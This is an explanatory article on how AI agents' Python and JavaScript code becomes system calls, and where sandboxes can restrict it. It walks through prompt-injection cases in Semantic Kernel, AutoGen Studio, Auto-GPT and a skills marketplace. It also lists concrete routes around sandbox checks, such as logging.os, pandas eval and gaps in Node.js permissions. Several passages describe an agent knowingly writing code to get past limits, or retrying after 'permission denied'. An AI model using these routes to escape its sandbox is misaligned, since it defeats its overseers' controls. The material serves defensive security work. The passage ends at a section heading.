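# Language runtimes between AI agents and the operating system: modules, system calls and sandboxing

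## What an agent's code runs on, and where it can be restricted

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) act on a computer. The model produces only text, which can include requests to read a file, search the web or run a script. Ordinary software called the host program finds each request in the text, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next request. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is a piece of software that the model can request by name.

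Many agents also write code. An agent sorting a folder of invoices may write a short Python script, which the host program runs, often before anyone has read it. Like any other program, the script can open files, connect to other computers and start other programs. Engineers and security researchers disagree about where to restrict such a script, and the disagreement concerns the layers of software between the Python code and the disk.

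### Processes, the kernel and system calls

A process is a running program, together with its memory and the other resources the operating system has given it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and divides it among processes. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019) explain in *Mechanism*, a chapter of their operating systems textbook, why processes need a kernel between them and the machine. A program runs fastest when the processor executes its instructions directly, but a process that could also control the disk directly could read or write all of it, so file permissions would protect nothing.

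Processors have two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, in which the processor does not execute certain instructions, including those that control the disk. If a process tries one, the kernel will probably kill it. The kernel itself runs in kernel mode, in which the processor executes all of these instructions.

A process in user mode that needs something from the disk must request it from the kernel through a system call. The process puts a number identifying the service, along with details such as a file name, in places the kernel has specified in advance. It then executes a special instruction, the trap, which switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an address that the kernel fixed when the machine started. If the process could choose that address, as the textbook points out, it could jump into the code that opens a file just after the permission check. The kernel examines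 the number and the details, carries out the request if it is allowed, and returns control to the program in user mode.

Early Unix systems had around twenty system calls, and most operating systems now have a few hundred. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* lists calls such as `open`, which opens a file; `read`, which reads from it; `connect`, which makes a network connection; and `execve`, which replaces the program running in a process with another. Programmers seldom write the trap instruction themselves. They call a library function, which copies the details into place and makes the system call.

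Code written in Python or JavaScript is further still from the kernel, because it is executed by a language runtime, a program that also supplies the language's standard modules, the libraries that come with it. Node.js is a runtime for JavaScript, and CPython is the usual one for Python. In Node.js, the `fs` module works with files and `child_process` starts other programs. Python's `os` and `subprocess` provide many of the same functions. When a script uses any of these modules, the runtime makes system calls on its behalf. The kernel receives these calls from the runtime's process, with no indication of which line of the script led to them.

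### Why a program holds all of its user's authority

When a process asks to open a file, the kernel's decision depends mainly on which user the process runs as. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, every process carries numeric user and group IDs. The effective user ID determines what the process may do with shared resources such as message queues. For files, Linux uses a separate filesystem user ID, which normally equals the effective user ID. If Alice starts Python, the process carries her user ID and can read every file she can.

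Child processes inherit these IDs. When Alice's script starts a shell and the shell starts a third program, all three normally run as Alice. A few programs change their effective ID when they start, so that an ordinary user can perform a specific privileged task, such as changing a password. The kernel also checks the IDs for operations that don't involve files, such as one process sending another a signal to stop. A script running as Alice can therefore ordinarily stop Alice's other programs.

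Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, gave this arrangement its current name in computer security, ambient authority, which they define as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix function `open()`. The caller supplies a file name but no credentials, and the request succeeds or fails according to who the caller is. The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. A program that works with capabilities can access only the resources it holds references to, so it can't open a file just by knowing its name.

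Ambient authority is too coarse. A system that attaches a list of permitted users to each file needs a known set of users. Miller and colleagues observe that the set of user accounts changes slowly, while processes come and go all the time, so such systems grant rights to accounts. In 2003 they knew of no such system that treated individual processes as separate holders of rights. They contrast this with the principle of least privilege, an old design rule that every program should run with only the rights its task requires.

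For most of the history of personal computing, the gap between that rule and practice was tolerable. A text editor has to be able to open any file its user picks, and the user has some reason to trust the company that made it. The user has no such reason to trust a script that a language model has just written, but the script starts with the same rights as the editor. An agent that needs one spreadsheet can typically reach every document, saved password file and access key in the account. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, needs access to local files, account credentials and keys for online services to be useful. They also count more than 100 entries for OpenClaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities since its release in November 2025, five of them critical and 41 of high severity.

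### Tool calls, shell commands and programs

An agent can issue its actions in three forms, which differ in how much the developer settled in advance.

In a structured tool call, the model names a function that the developer wrote and supplies only its arguments. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The model outputs a call to a weather tool with the user's location as the argument, and the host program runs the tool and adds the forecast to the model's input. The model then calls a second tool, which writes the rows to a file.

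The same job could go through a shell, the program that takes typed commands and starts other programs. With Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the model Claude supplies a command, and the developer's application runs it in a shell and returns the output. The application keeps the same shell process running between calls, so the working directory and any files from earlier commands are still there. OpenAI offers a similar tool, which runs commands either in containers (isolated environments) on its own servers or on the developer's machine. For the forecast, the model would supply one command to download the data and another to add it to the file, and the shell would start a new process for each.

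The model could instead write a Python program that does the whole job, and the host program would pass it to an interpreter, the part of a language runtime that executes source code. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, has a plugin that runs the model's Python in an isolated cloud environment.

Whichever form the agent uses, some process must call `connect` to reach the weather service, and some process must open and write to the spreadsheet file. Code that only adds up numbers in its own memory needs no system calls, but it changes nothing outside that memory. Anything an agent does to a file, a network connection or another program requires a system call to the kernel.

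The three forms also overlap. A Python program can start a shell through `subprocess`, and a shell can start Python wherever Python is installed. Even a structured tool call can accidentally become a program, as Microsoft found in its Semantic Kernel framework. Microsoft's researchers built a hotel-finding agent in which the model supplied only a city name. By default, the framework inserted that name into a line of Python and evaluated the line, so Python code in the name could run too. The model could in effect write programs with a tool that the developer would have thought of as a search box. One prompt was enough to launch the calculator program on the researchers' machine. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

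### Mistaken code and hostile code

The simplest way an agent's code can do harm is by mistake. For example, if the model gets a path wrong, a script meant to empty a temporary folder can empty the parent folder instead.

Prompt injection is text in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. Microsoft found a second flaw in Semantic Kernel, in the plugin that ran Python in the cloud, that such text could exploit. The plugin had a helper function for copying files from the isolated environment to the user's computer. A developer had accidentally exposed this function to the model, and nothing checked the destination. Injected text could tell the agent to write a malicious script in the cloud and then copy it to the folder of programs that Windows starts at sign-in. Both steps were well-formed tool calls. Microsoft's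 researchers blamed the design of the tools, since the model had turned language into tool calls as it was built to do. They advise developers to treat every value that the model can influence as if an attacker had chosen it.

A model can also knowingly exceed its instructions with no outsider involved. "Knowingly" here means that the limit is in the model's input and the model writes code to get past it, perhaps because the limit prevents it from finishing the task. The word need not imply anything about a mind.

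Unlike mistaken code, code that results from prompt injection or knowing excess is hostile, meaning that it is written to get around its restrictions. This difference matters little for the barrier between user mode and kernel mode. The textbook *Mechanism* notes that processes misbehave either by design or through bugs, and that a modern operating system typically terminates the offender in both cases. The difference matters more for weaker barriers. Suppose a host program rejects every script that contains the name of the function that deletes folders. That check will catch many mistakes, because a mistaken script isn't written to avoid it, but hostile code can reach the function without spelling out its name. The hotel agent had a check of roughly this type, a list of forbidden names, and Microsoft's researchers got past it by using names that weren't on the list.

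The agent's loop can help hostile code get past a barrier. The host program adds the result of every attempt, including error messages, to the model's input, so each refusal can inform the next attempt. The loop also makes hostile code harder to distinguish from ordinary code. A model that gets a "permission denied" message may try another way to reach the same file as routine debugging, with no injected text and no sign of a plan. For whoever builds the barrier, that second attempt counts as hostile code because it probes for a way around the barrier.

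Security instructions to the model cannot replace a barrier. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied usually keep these instructions in text files that the host program adds to the model's input. Only the model applies them, and later input can override them.

### The choice of layer

Few people who work on agents would let model-written code run without limits. OpenAI tells developers who use its shell tool to always run code in a sandbox, which is any arrangement that limits what the code can reach. Developers can and do combine several layers of restriction, but people disagree about which layer to rely on if the code is hostile.

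One option is to restrict the language so that the interpreter accepts only constructs known to be harmless. Microsoft did this to fix the hotel agent's flaw, limiting search filters to a short list of operations such as comparisons and arithmetic. Another is to put permission checks in the runtime, where the standard modules can refuse a request before it becomes a system call. Node.js and Deno, a rival JavaScript runtime, both have such checks. The kernel can instead confine the whole process from outside, leaving the language and its modules unchanged. Pirch and colleagues similarly argue for protecting agents with established operating system techniques. Finally, the code can be given no modules at all, only the few functions its task requires. This applies a principle that Miller and colleagues defended for software in general, that a program should hold specific capabilities and no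 ambient authority.

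## How a line of JavaScript or Python becomes a system call

Suppose a user asks an agent to total a month's sales. The project folder contains `sales.csv`, a text file with a date and an amount on each line below a row of column names, and the agent has to write the total to `summary.txt`. For Node.js, the model might write:

```js
const fs = require('node:fs');

fs.readFile('sales.csv', 'utf8', (err, text) => {
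  if (err) throw err;
  let total = 0;
  for (const line of text.trim().split('\n').slice(1)) {
    total += Number(line.split(',')[1]);
  }
  fs.writeFile('summary.txt', `Total: ${total}\n`, (err) => {
    if (err) throw err;
  });
});
```

For CPython, it might write:

```python
import csv

with open('sales.csv', newline='') as source:
    total = sum(float(row['amount']) for row in csv.DictReader(source))

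with open('summary.txt', 'w') as target:
    target.write(f'Total: {total}\n')
```

Both scripts need the kernel to open one file, read it, open another and write to it. The two runtimes pass these requests to the kernel in different ways, but both lose information that a security check could use, such as which part of the program made the request.

### Reading a file in Node.js

Node.js runs JavaScript with V8, the engine from Google's Chrome browser. JavaScript has no functions for files, so Node.js supplies its own in the `fs` module. Much of that module is written in JavaScript, in a source file called `lib/fs.js`. This code checks the arguments and fills in defaults, but it can't make a system call. For that it uses a binding, the compiled code that connects a function in the language to the operating system. A line near the top of `lib/fs.js` calls `internalBinding('fs')` to fetch the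 binding for files, which is written in C++.

A blog post, *Node JS internals*, follows the function `fs.open` through one version of the source code. `fs.readFile` begins with the same step, which goes as follows:

1. The JavaScript code creates a request object, which holds the function to run once the file is open.
2. It calls `binding.open` with the path, some flags (for reading or for writing, for instance) and the request object.
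3. The C++ code wraps the request object so that it can find it again later, and calls `uv_fs_open`, a function in a C library called libuv.
4. libuv copies the path, adds the job to a queue and returns immediately. The script carries on with whatever comes next.
5. A worker thread takes the job from the queue and makes the system call. (A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a process can run at the same time.)
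6. When the call returns, libuv runs a C++ function on the main thread, which finds the request object and calls the waiting JavaScript function with the result.

The queue exists because opening a file can take a while, for example on a slow network drive, and the thread that makes the call has to wait. A Node.js program normally runs all its JavaScript on one thread, so a wait there would hold up everything else. According to its *Design overview*, libuv, which was originally written for Node.js, therefore runs file operations in a thread pool, a fixed group of worker threads shared by the whole process. The pool has four threads by default, so a script that requests twenty files at once will have at most four of those operations under way at any moment.

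After opening the file, `readFile` sends three more jobs through the same queue to get the file's size, read its contents and close it. Different workers may handle them. Node.js also has `fs.readFileSync`, which makes the script wait. For this call, Node.js gives libuv no function to run afterwards, so libuv skips the queue and does the work on the calling thread. The kernel receives much the same system calls either way.

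libuv's *File system operations* lists the Unix equivalent of each of its functions. `uv_fs_open` corresponds to `open`, `uv_fs_read` to `preadv`, `uv_fs_write` to `pwritev` and `uv_fs_close` to `close`. `preadv` and `pwritev` are general forms of `read` and `write` that can start at a chosen position and use several areas of memory. The sales script needs neither feature, so the simpler calls are enough.

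On Linux, strace prints the system calls a process makes. For the sales script, the relevant part of the output would look roughly like the listing below. The listing is an illustration, not recorded output. Its file size and total are invented, and details vary between versions.

```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "sales.csv", O_RDONLY|O_CLOEXEC) = 17   # open the input
statx(17, ...) = 0                                       # get its size
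read(17, "date,amount\n...", 1084) = 1084                # copy it into memory
close(17) = 0
openat(AT_FDCWD, "summary.txt",
       O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC|O_CLOEXEC, 0666) = 17    # create or empty the output
write(17, "Total: 48210.5\n", 15) = 15                   # write 15 bytes
close(17) = 0
```

`openat` is the form of `open` that current Linux systems mostly use, and `AT_FDCWD` means the path starts from the process's current folder. The addition needs no system call, so it doesn't appear.

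The number 17 is a file descriptor, which the kernel returns when it opens a file and the process then uses to refer to that file. The kernel checks the user's rights at that point and normally doesn't check them again for each read. A descriptor is close to a capability, since holding it is enough to use the file. The path appears only in the `openat` call. The later `read` contains just the number, which the kernel can reuse for `summary.txt` once the script has closed `sales.csv`.

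Calls from the thread pool also carry very little information about where a request came from. The kernel can identify the thread that made a call, but every file operation in the program goes through the same few workers. If the script loaded a third-party package for parsing CSV files, and that package secretly opened a password file, the request would come from the same workers as the request for `sales.csv`. Even a debugger that stopped the worker at that instant would show libuv's functions on its stack, but none of the JavaScript that led to the call.

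From version 1.45, libuv could pass some file operations to io_uring, a Linux interface through which a process places requests in a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel. The kernel can then open or read a file without receiving a separate `open` or `read` call, so a rule that covers only those calls would miss the operation. Version 1.49 made the thread pool the default again. Node.js's main source tree has included libuv 1.52.1 since March 2026, so these operations normally go through the thread pool as ordinary system calls.

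### Network connections in Node.js

libuv handles network connections differently. If the script also uploaded the total to a server, libuv would open a socket, the kernel's object for one end of a network connection, and put it in non-blocking mode. In this mode a call that can't finish immediately returns instead of waiting. libuv then uses epoll, a Linux facility that reports which of a set of sockets are ready, and similar facilities on other systems. It has no equivalent for files that works across platforms, which is why file operations go to the thread pool.

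On each turn of the event loop, libuv runs any timers that are due, waits for socket events, and runs the functions registered to handle them. All of this happens on the loop's thread, which in an ordinary script is also the thread that runs the JavaScript.

Before a program can upload data to a server by name, it has to find the server's numeric address. The usual function for this, `getaddrinfo`, blocks the calling thread, so libuv runs the lookup in the thread pool and then makes the connection from the event loop. The `connect` call identifies the server only by its numeric address and port. Many websites can share one address, so a check on `connect` often can't establish which site the script requested.

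### Reading a file in CPython

On this path, the CPython thread that runs the script makes the system call itself and waits for the result, without an event loop or thread pool.

A Python script can call the built-in function `open` without importing anything. This is the same function as `open` in the `io` module, which is mostly written in C. For a text file, `open` creates three objects, one inside another. The innermost, `FileIO`, holds the file descriptor and is the only one that makes system calls. A buffer around it collects data so that the process can read or write larger pieces at a time, and the outermost object converts between bytes and text.

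Python's `os` module is a Python file that gets most of its functions from a compiled module, called `posix` on Linux and macOS. That module's source file, `posixmodule.c`, contains the C code for functions such as `os.open`, `os.remove` and `os.mkdir`. It also contains the code for `os.system`, which passes commands to the C library's `system()` function, and that function starts a shell to run them.

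`open('sales.csv')` and `os.open('sales.csv', os.O_RDONLY)` reach the same system call through different C code. Replacing `os.open` with a version that has more checks therefore doesn't affect the built-in `open`, and neither does banning imports of `os`.

For the sales script, strace would show something like this, again as an illustration:

```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "sales.csv", O_RDONLY|O_CLOEXEC) = 3
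fstat(3, ...) = 0                           # make sure it isn't a folder
ioctl(3, TCGETS, ...) = -1 ENOTTY           # is it a terminal? (some versions)
lseek(3, 0, SEEK_CUR) = 0                   # find the current position
read(3, "date,amount\n...", 8192) = 1084
read(3, "", 8192) = 0                       # nothing left
close(3) = 0
openat(AT_FDCWD, "summary.txt",
       O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC|O_CLOEXEC, 0666) = 3
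...                                         # the same housekeeping again
write(3, "Total: 48210.5\n", 15) = 15
close(3) = 0
```

`target.write(...)` only puts the text in a buffer. CPython makes the `write` system call later, when the `with` block ends and closes the file. In a longer program, unrelated code could run in between, and a tool that stopped the process at each system call and recorded the current line of Python would then attribute the call to the wrong line.

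CPython lets a program observe these operations before they reach the kernel. Since version 3.8, the runtime has raised audit events when it is about to do something of interest, and a program can register a function, called a hook, to receive them. Python's *Audit events table* lists each event and the data it carries. For example, opening a file by either route raises an event with the path, mode and flags.

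An audit hook receives only the information the runtime has when it raises the event, which may not be much. One event in the table covers calls through `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python code call functions in compiled libraries directly. That event includes the function's memory address and arguments, but the address doesn't show what the function will do. *PEP 578*, the design document that proposed audit hooks for Python, says they aren't a sandbox because they don't attempt to prevent malicious behaviour. They are meant to connect Python to the monitoring systems that organisations already use.

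### Starting another program

Agents often do a job by running an existing program. To count the lines in `sales.csv`, a script could run the Unix program `wc` with `child_process.spawn('wc', ['-l', 'sales.csv'])` in Node.js or `subprocess.Popen(['wc', '-l', 'sales.csv'])` in Python.

In Node.js, the JavaScript part of `child_process` prepares the arguments and passes them to a C++ binding, `process_wrap.cc`, which calls libuv's `uv_spawn`. Debian's listing of the Node.js 20 source files shows this binding in the same folder as the code for the runtime's permission checks. The folder also contains `spawn_sync.cc`, which handles the `child_process` functions that wait for the program to finish, and `tcp_wrap.cc`, which handles network connections.

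In Python, `subprocess` passes the arguments to a C function in `_posixsubprocess.c`. If the script also supplies a Python function to run in the new process before the other program starts, the C code first calls `PyOS_BeforeFork`. According to Python's documentation, this call prepares some of the interpreter's internal state before the process is cloned. The `wc` example supplies no such function, so the C code skips the call.

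From there, the two runtimes do much the same thing on Linux. The runtime asks the kernel for a new process, which starts out with a copy of the parent's memory or, in a faster variant, briefly shares it. The new process then calls `execve` to replace its program with `wc`:

```
parent:  clone(...) = 4312                              # create process 4312
child:   execve("/usr/bin/wc", ["wc", "-l", "sales.csv"], ...) = 0
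child:   openat(AT_FDCWD, "sales.csv", O_RDONLY) = 3    # wc opens the file itself
child:   read(3, ...) = 1084
child:   write(1, "61 sales.csv\n", 13) = 13            # the result, for the parent
parent:  wait4(4312, ...) = 4312                        # collect the exit status
```

The runtime's own checks no longer apply after `execve`. Suppose a developer modifies the Python interpreter's `open` to refuse any path outside the project folder. The modified function is code in the memory of the Python process, and `execve` discards that memory and loads `wc` in its place. When `wc` opens a file, it calls the C library, which makes the system call without running any Python code. Audit hooks and permission lists inside Node.js have the same limit.

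After `execve`, the new program keeps the user IDs and the ambient authority that comes with them, the current folder, and any restrictions that the kernel has attached to the process, such as a system call filter. It also keeps open file descriptors, unless the process has marked them with a flag such as `O_CLOEXEC`, which appears in the traces above. This flag tells the kernel to close the descriptor when the process calls `execve`, and older libuv source code already tries to set it each time it opens a file. Without the flag, `wc` would inherit any file that was open in the parent, whatever that file's permissions.

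Runtimes can pass settings to new programs through environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a process normally passes to the programs it starts. The Node.js documentation page *Permissions* describes using the `NODE_OPTIONS` variable to switch on Node.js' built-in permission checks in other Node.js processes. `wc` and shells ignore that variable.

A check that runs before `execve` launches a program has to rely on the program's name and arguments to predict what it will do. This is fairly easy for `wc`, but a shell's arguments may include a long string containing several commands, and predicting what that string will do requires interpreting it exactly as the shell would.

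The arguments can also be unreliable. When a developer added a missing audit event to Python's C code for starting programs, a reviewer pointed out that an object from a user-defined class might return one value to the hook and another to the function that starts the program. The hook could then approve one command while a different one runs. The runtime can avoid this by first converting the arguments to plain text and using that same copy for both the check and the launch.

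### System calls that the runtime makes for itself

The traces above leave out most of what strace would print. Before the first line of either script runs, the runtime has typically made hundreds of system calls. The dynamic linker finds and opens the C library and other shared libraries with `openat`, then maps them into memory with `mmap`. CPython looks for its standard modules on disk, then searches several folders and opens more files when the script reaches `import csv`. Node.js sets up its event loop with epoll and starts worker threads with `clone`. While the script runs, both runtimes request memory from the kernel with `mmap` or `brk`, and their threads wait for one another with `futex`.

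None of this is specific to sales figures, but the task needs it. A system call filter that allowed only the calls in the short traces would stop Python from starting.

Much of the runtime's housekeeping uses the same system calls as the task. CPython uses `openat` both to load `csv.py` and to read `sales.csv`, so a rule that applies to all `openat` calls can't allow one and forbid the other. `clone` creates both worker threads and new processes, and only its flags distinguish the two.

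A system call filter can be much stricter if it is applied after the interpreter has loaded its libraries. *Running Untrusted Python Code*, a programmer's account of a small sandbox, describes a Python process that starts with normal permissions, irrevocably restricts itself and only then executes the untrusted code. The filter lets the process write to standard output and standard error, and returns a "not permitted" error for other system calls.

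Under such a filter, neither `open` call in the sales script would succeed. Even `import csv` would fail unless the process had already loaded the module. The host program would have to put the contents of `sales.csv` into the process's memory before applying the filter, and then write `summary.txt` itself from what the script printed. That is practical for a job this small, but an agent that installs packages and runs test suites needs to open files and start programs throughout its work, so its filter has to be much looser.

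### Where a check can sit

A rule such as "this script may write only inside the project folder" can be enforced at several points on these paths. Suppose the project folder already contains a `summary.txt` that is a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location, and that it leads to the user's shell settings, outside the folder.

The script contains the harmless name `summary.txt`. Name lookup and import find the function that writes files, but don't yet involve a path. The binding receives `summary.txt` as text and can combine it with the current folder, but the result still looks like a path inside the project. According to Node.js' documentation, its permission checks follow symbolic links even to places outside the permitted folders, so users should make sure that those folders contain no relative symbolic links.

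At the entry to the kernel, a system call filter has even less information about the path. It can examine only the memory address where the text `summary.txt` begins, not the text itself. *Running Untrusted Python Code* notes that the rules of such a filter can specify file descriptors but not which files the process may use. After the filter runs, the kernel follows the link to the settings file. A check at this point applies to the file that the process would actually change, so it can refuse the write. But nothing available to the check shows that the script's author meant to write a summary, or whether the request came from the script or from a package it had loaded.

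The last place is outside the machine the script runs on. If that is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, the write damages only the virtual machine's settings file. The host program can copy out `summary.txt` afterwards and discard the rest. The host doesn't need to interpret paths inside the virtual machine, but it still has to decide which files go in, which come out and which network connections to allow.

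The table sets out what a check has to work with at each place.

| Place | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | The whole script, including parts that may never run, and any path written out in full | Values that exist only once the script runs, such as a path built from pieces; often the code of packages that the script loads |
| Name lookup and import | The name of the module or function and, usually, the code that asked for it | The arguments of later calls; uses of objects that the script can reach without looking up the forbidden name |
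| Binding | The operation, its flags and the path as the script gave it; the calling functions, if the check inspects the stack | Where symbolic links lead; anything done by native code that bypasses the binding, or by another program after `execve` |
| System call entry | The number of the call, simple arguments such as flags and descriptor numbers, and the process and thread | The text of the path, for a filter that receives only its address; the module that asked; the site name behind a network address |
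| Kernel object | The actual file or socket, the operation and the process's user IDs | The module that asked; the path or site that the script's author meant |
| Machine boundary | Network traffic, and the files or disks that the host shares with the machine | Which process or script acted; usually the contents of encrypted traffic and the meaning of changes inside the machine |

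## What each standard module lets an agent do

A check needs rules about what to refuse, wherever it sits. The obvious way to write those rules is by standard module, because a script has to name most of the modules it uses. The table groups the modules by what they let an unrestricted script do.

| Power | Node.js | Python | What a script can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | `fs` | `open`, `os`, `shutil`, `pathlib` | Read, change and delete the user's files |
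| Processes | `child_process` | `subprocess`, `os.system` | Start any program on the machine, including a shell |
| Network | `net`, `http`, `dns` | `socket`, `urllib` | Send data out, download code, contact other services on the same machine |
| Native code | compiled addons, `node:ffi` | `ctypes`, compiled extension modules | Make system calls directly and change the runtime's own memory |
| Loading and evaluating code | `module`, `vm`, `eval` | `importlib`, `exec`, `eval` | Run text as code, or load a module whose name the script builds as it runs |
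| Deserialisation (rebuilding objects from stored data) | no close equivalent | `pickle` | Run functions that the author of the data chose |
| Environment variables and signals | `process.env`, `process.kill` | `os.environ`, `os.kill` | Read access keys kept in variables, change how new programs behave, stop other programs |
| Debugging | `inspector` | `pdb`, `sys.remote_exec` | Inspect a running program and run code inside it |

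Module names can mislead. In Node.js, `os` mostly reports facts about the machine, such as how much memory it has. In Python, `os` can delete files, start programs, read environment variables and send signals, so a developer who allows it just to join two parts of a path also allows all of these. Some powers need no import. Python's `eval`, `exec` and `open` are built in, and `process` is available everywhere in a Node.js program. A script can even send data out through `dns`, a module for looking up addresses, by putting the data in the names it looks up.

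Node.js divides its permission flags in a similar way. A user can separately allow file reads, file writes, network access, child processes, native addons and calls through `node:ffi`, a module that calls compiled libraries and is included only in some builds. A script with one of these permissions can often use it to get another.

### Powers that lead to other powers

If a developer forbids a script to use `fs` but lets it use `child_process`, the script can still read a file with `cat`, delete one with `rm`, or start a second copy of Node.js without the permission flags. The runtime's checks don't apply to programs the script starts. A script that can start any program can therefore do anything the user's account can do, except where the kernel restricts the process.

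Native code has the same effect without a new process. A compiled function called through `ctypes` or `node:ffi` runs inside the runtime's process and can access all of its memory. It can make a system call without going through the binding that contains the check, or overwrite the data the check relies on. Only restrictions enforced from outside the runtime still apply.

Evaluating text as code gives an agent less power, because code that a script passes to `exec` can normally do only what the script could already do. An attacker would mainly use `exec` to hide code from a check that reads only the source text.

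`pickle` saves Python objects to a file and rebuilds them later. The file can name functions for Python to call while rebuilding the objects, so loading an outsider's pickle file amounts to running the outsider's program. Loading a JSON file produces only data such as text, numbers and lists. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a deserialisation flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running models. A crafted model file could execute code as the library loaded it, before the model had produced anything. Text files can also be dangerous if the program that reads them runs part of their contents as code. LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, had a prompt-loading function that passed part of the prompt file to `eval`.

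Writing a file can also lead to code execution, though perhaps not until later. Python looks for modules in the script's own folder before it looks in its standard library. Agent code that can write only to the project folder can still create a file there called `csv.py`, and the sales script from the previous section will load that file the next time it reaches `import csv`. By then the user may be running the script themselves, outside any sandbox. Programs also execute or follow instructions in other files, such as shell settings, scheduled jobs and project build scripts.

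Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, ran each piece of generated code in a Docker container. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes how attackers could escape by overwriting `docker-compose.yml`, a settings file Docker uses to create containers. ("RCE" stands for remote code execution, in which an outsider gets a machine to run code of their choosing.) Although the container limited the code while it ran, the code could change the settings for the next container.

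Network access can let an agent start programs if a service on the same machine starts them on request. Microsoft found this problem in a development version of AutoGen Studio, its interface for building prototype agents, which listened on a local network port for requests to start helper programs. It accepted requests only from pages on the same machine, which would have stopped a hostile website open in the developer's ordinary browser. But an agent's browsing tool also ran on that machine, and a hostile page opened by the tool could connect to the port. The login check skipped the address for these requests because its designers expected the code behind that address to do its own checking, but that code did not. The page could then name any program, and AutoGen Studio would start it under the developer's account. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the code reached a packaged release, so it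 affected only people who had built AutoGen Studio from the development source.

### Access through modules that look harmless

A list of forbidden modules is incomplete even if it names every module in the table. When a Python module imports another, the imported module becomes an attribute that other code can read. For example, Python's `logging` module imports `os`, so a script allowed to import only `logging` can still reach `os` as `logging.os`. In Node.js, a variable inside a module stays private unless the module exports it, so this route is usually closed.

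Third-party libraries add many more such references. The data analysis library pandas holds a reference to `os` a few levels down, and Liu and colleagues used it to get past sandboxes that restricted Python's imports. They also used a third-party library to get past an earlier fix for a code execution flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data. Python objects also hold references to their classes, which lead to more of the interpreter. The hotel agent's flaw in Semantic Kernel (CVE-2026-26030) depended on these references.

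Modules can also provide a power directly, under another name. The pandas function for reading CSV files accepts any path, as well as web addresses. pandas also has its own `eval` for formulas over columns. Ma and colleagues report that an attacker could run commands on the host by getting the agent framework Langroid to pass this `eval` a malicious expression. The functions in pandas cover at least three rows of the table above, though a developer who allows it for a data analysis agent probably thinks of it only as a tool for calculations on tabular data.

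The Node.js documentation is frank about similar routes around its own file permissions:

- `node:sqlite` opens database files, and Node.js doesn't guarantee that restrictions on `fs` will stop a script from reaching files through it.
- `crypto.createPrivateKey()` can load a key from a URL through OpenSSL, the cryptography library that Node.js includes. Depending on the configuration, OpenSSL may then read files, hardware devices or the network, without regard to the file and network permissions. Node.js therefore has a separate flag for this feature.
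- Node.js can write trace files, which record events inside the runtime, to a location set by whoever starts it. The permission checks may miss some of these files.
- A script can use a file descriptor that is already open without passing the path check. If the host program opened a private file before it restricted the script, the script may be able to read it.

Node.js can also write a diagnostic report to a file on request, to help developers investigate a crash. By default, the report includes the process's environment variables, where many applications keep their access keys.

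A script restricted by Node.js permissions can still call an internal function that signals another Node.js process to open its inspector, the interface for debuggers. A debugger that connects to the inspector can run code in that process. No Node.js permission covers this call, and it works on any Node.js process run by the same user, whether or not that process has permission checks. The documentation advises running the two processes as different users or isolating them with the operating system.

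To know what a module allows, a developer would have to examine its functions, everything it imports and every file or service those functions can reach. This takes an afternoon for a small module but is hardly feasible for pandas, and a new version of pandas could change what it allows.

### An agent's tools are modules too

The tools that a host program offers a model have the same range of powers as standard modules. A tool that saves a file gives the model much the same power as `fs`, and one that runs a command gives it the power of `child_process`. Tools usually run with the user's ambient authority, in the host program's process or in a helper program alongside it, even when the model's own code is sandboxed.

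Many of these tools now come from outsiders. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agent skills, reusable packages of instructions and code for a kind of task. It likens a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine. Skills spread through marketplaces much as libraries do, and carry the same risks. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into one large marketplace and stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser passwords.

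The file-copying flaw in Semantic Kernel's Python plugin, CVE-2026-25592, shows how easily a developer can give a model such a power by accident. The plugin runs the model's code in the cloud, but its functions for copying files in and out run on the host, in the agent's own process. In the version for .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#, one of these functions, `DownloadFileAsync`, fetches a file from the cloud environment and writes it to the host path given by `localFilePath`.

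`DownloadFileAsync` was marked with the C# attribute `[KernelFunction]`. An attribute is a label that other code can read, and Semantic Kernel uses this one to find functions to offer to the model as tools. The model could therefore call `DownloadFileAsync` and choose its arguments, including `localFilePath`. Nothing checked that path, so the model could write anywhere on the host that the agent's user account could. Microsoft points out that copying a script to the Windows Startup folder therefore required no weakness in the cloud environment's isolation.

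The upload function had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so injected text could make the agent copy a private key into the cloud environment, where the model's code could read it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw mainly by removing the label from the download function, so that the model could no longer call it. For developers who call the function from their own code, Microsoft also added a check that works out the full path and compares it with a list of allowed folders. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists version 1.71.0 as the first with the fix and classes the flaw as path traversal, in which a program fails to keep a path inside a permitted folder. The missing check fits that class, but adding only the check would still have let the model write to the host's allowed folders,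 which nobody had intended. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10. In an assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 9 February 2026.

### Two mistakes in a path check

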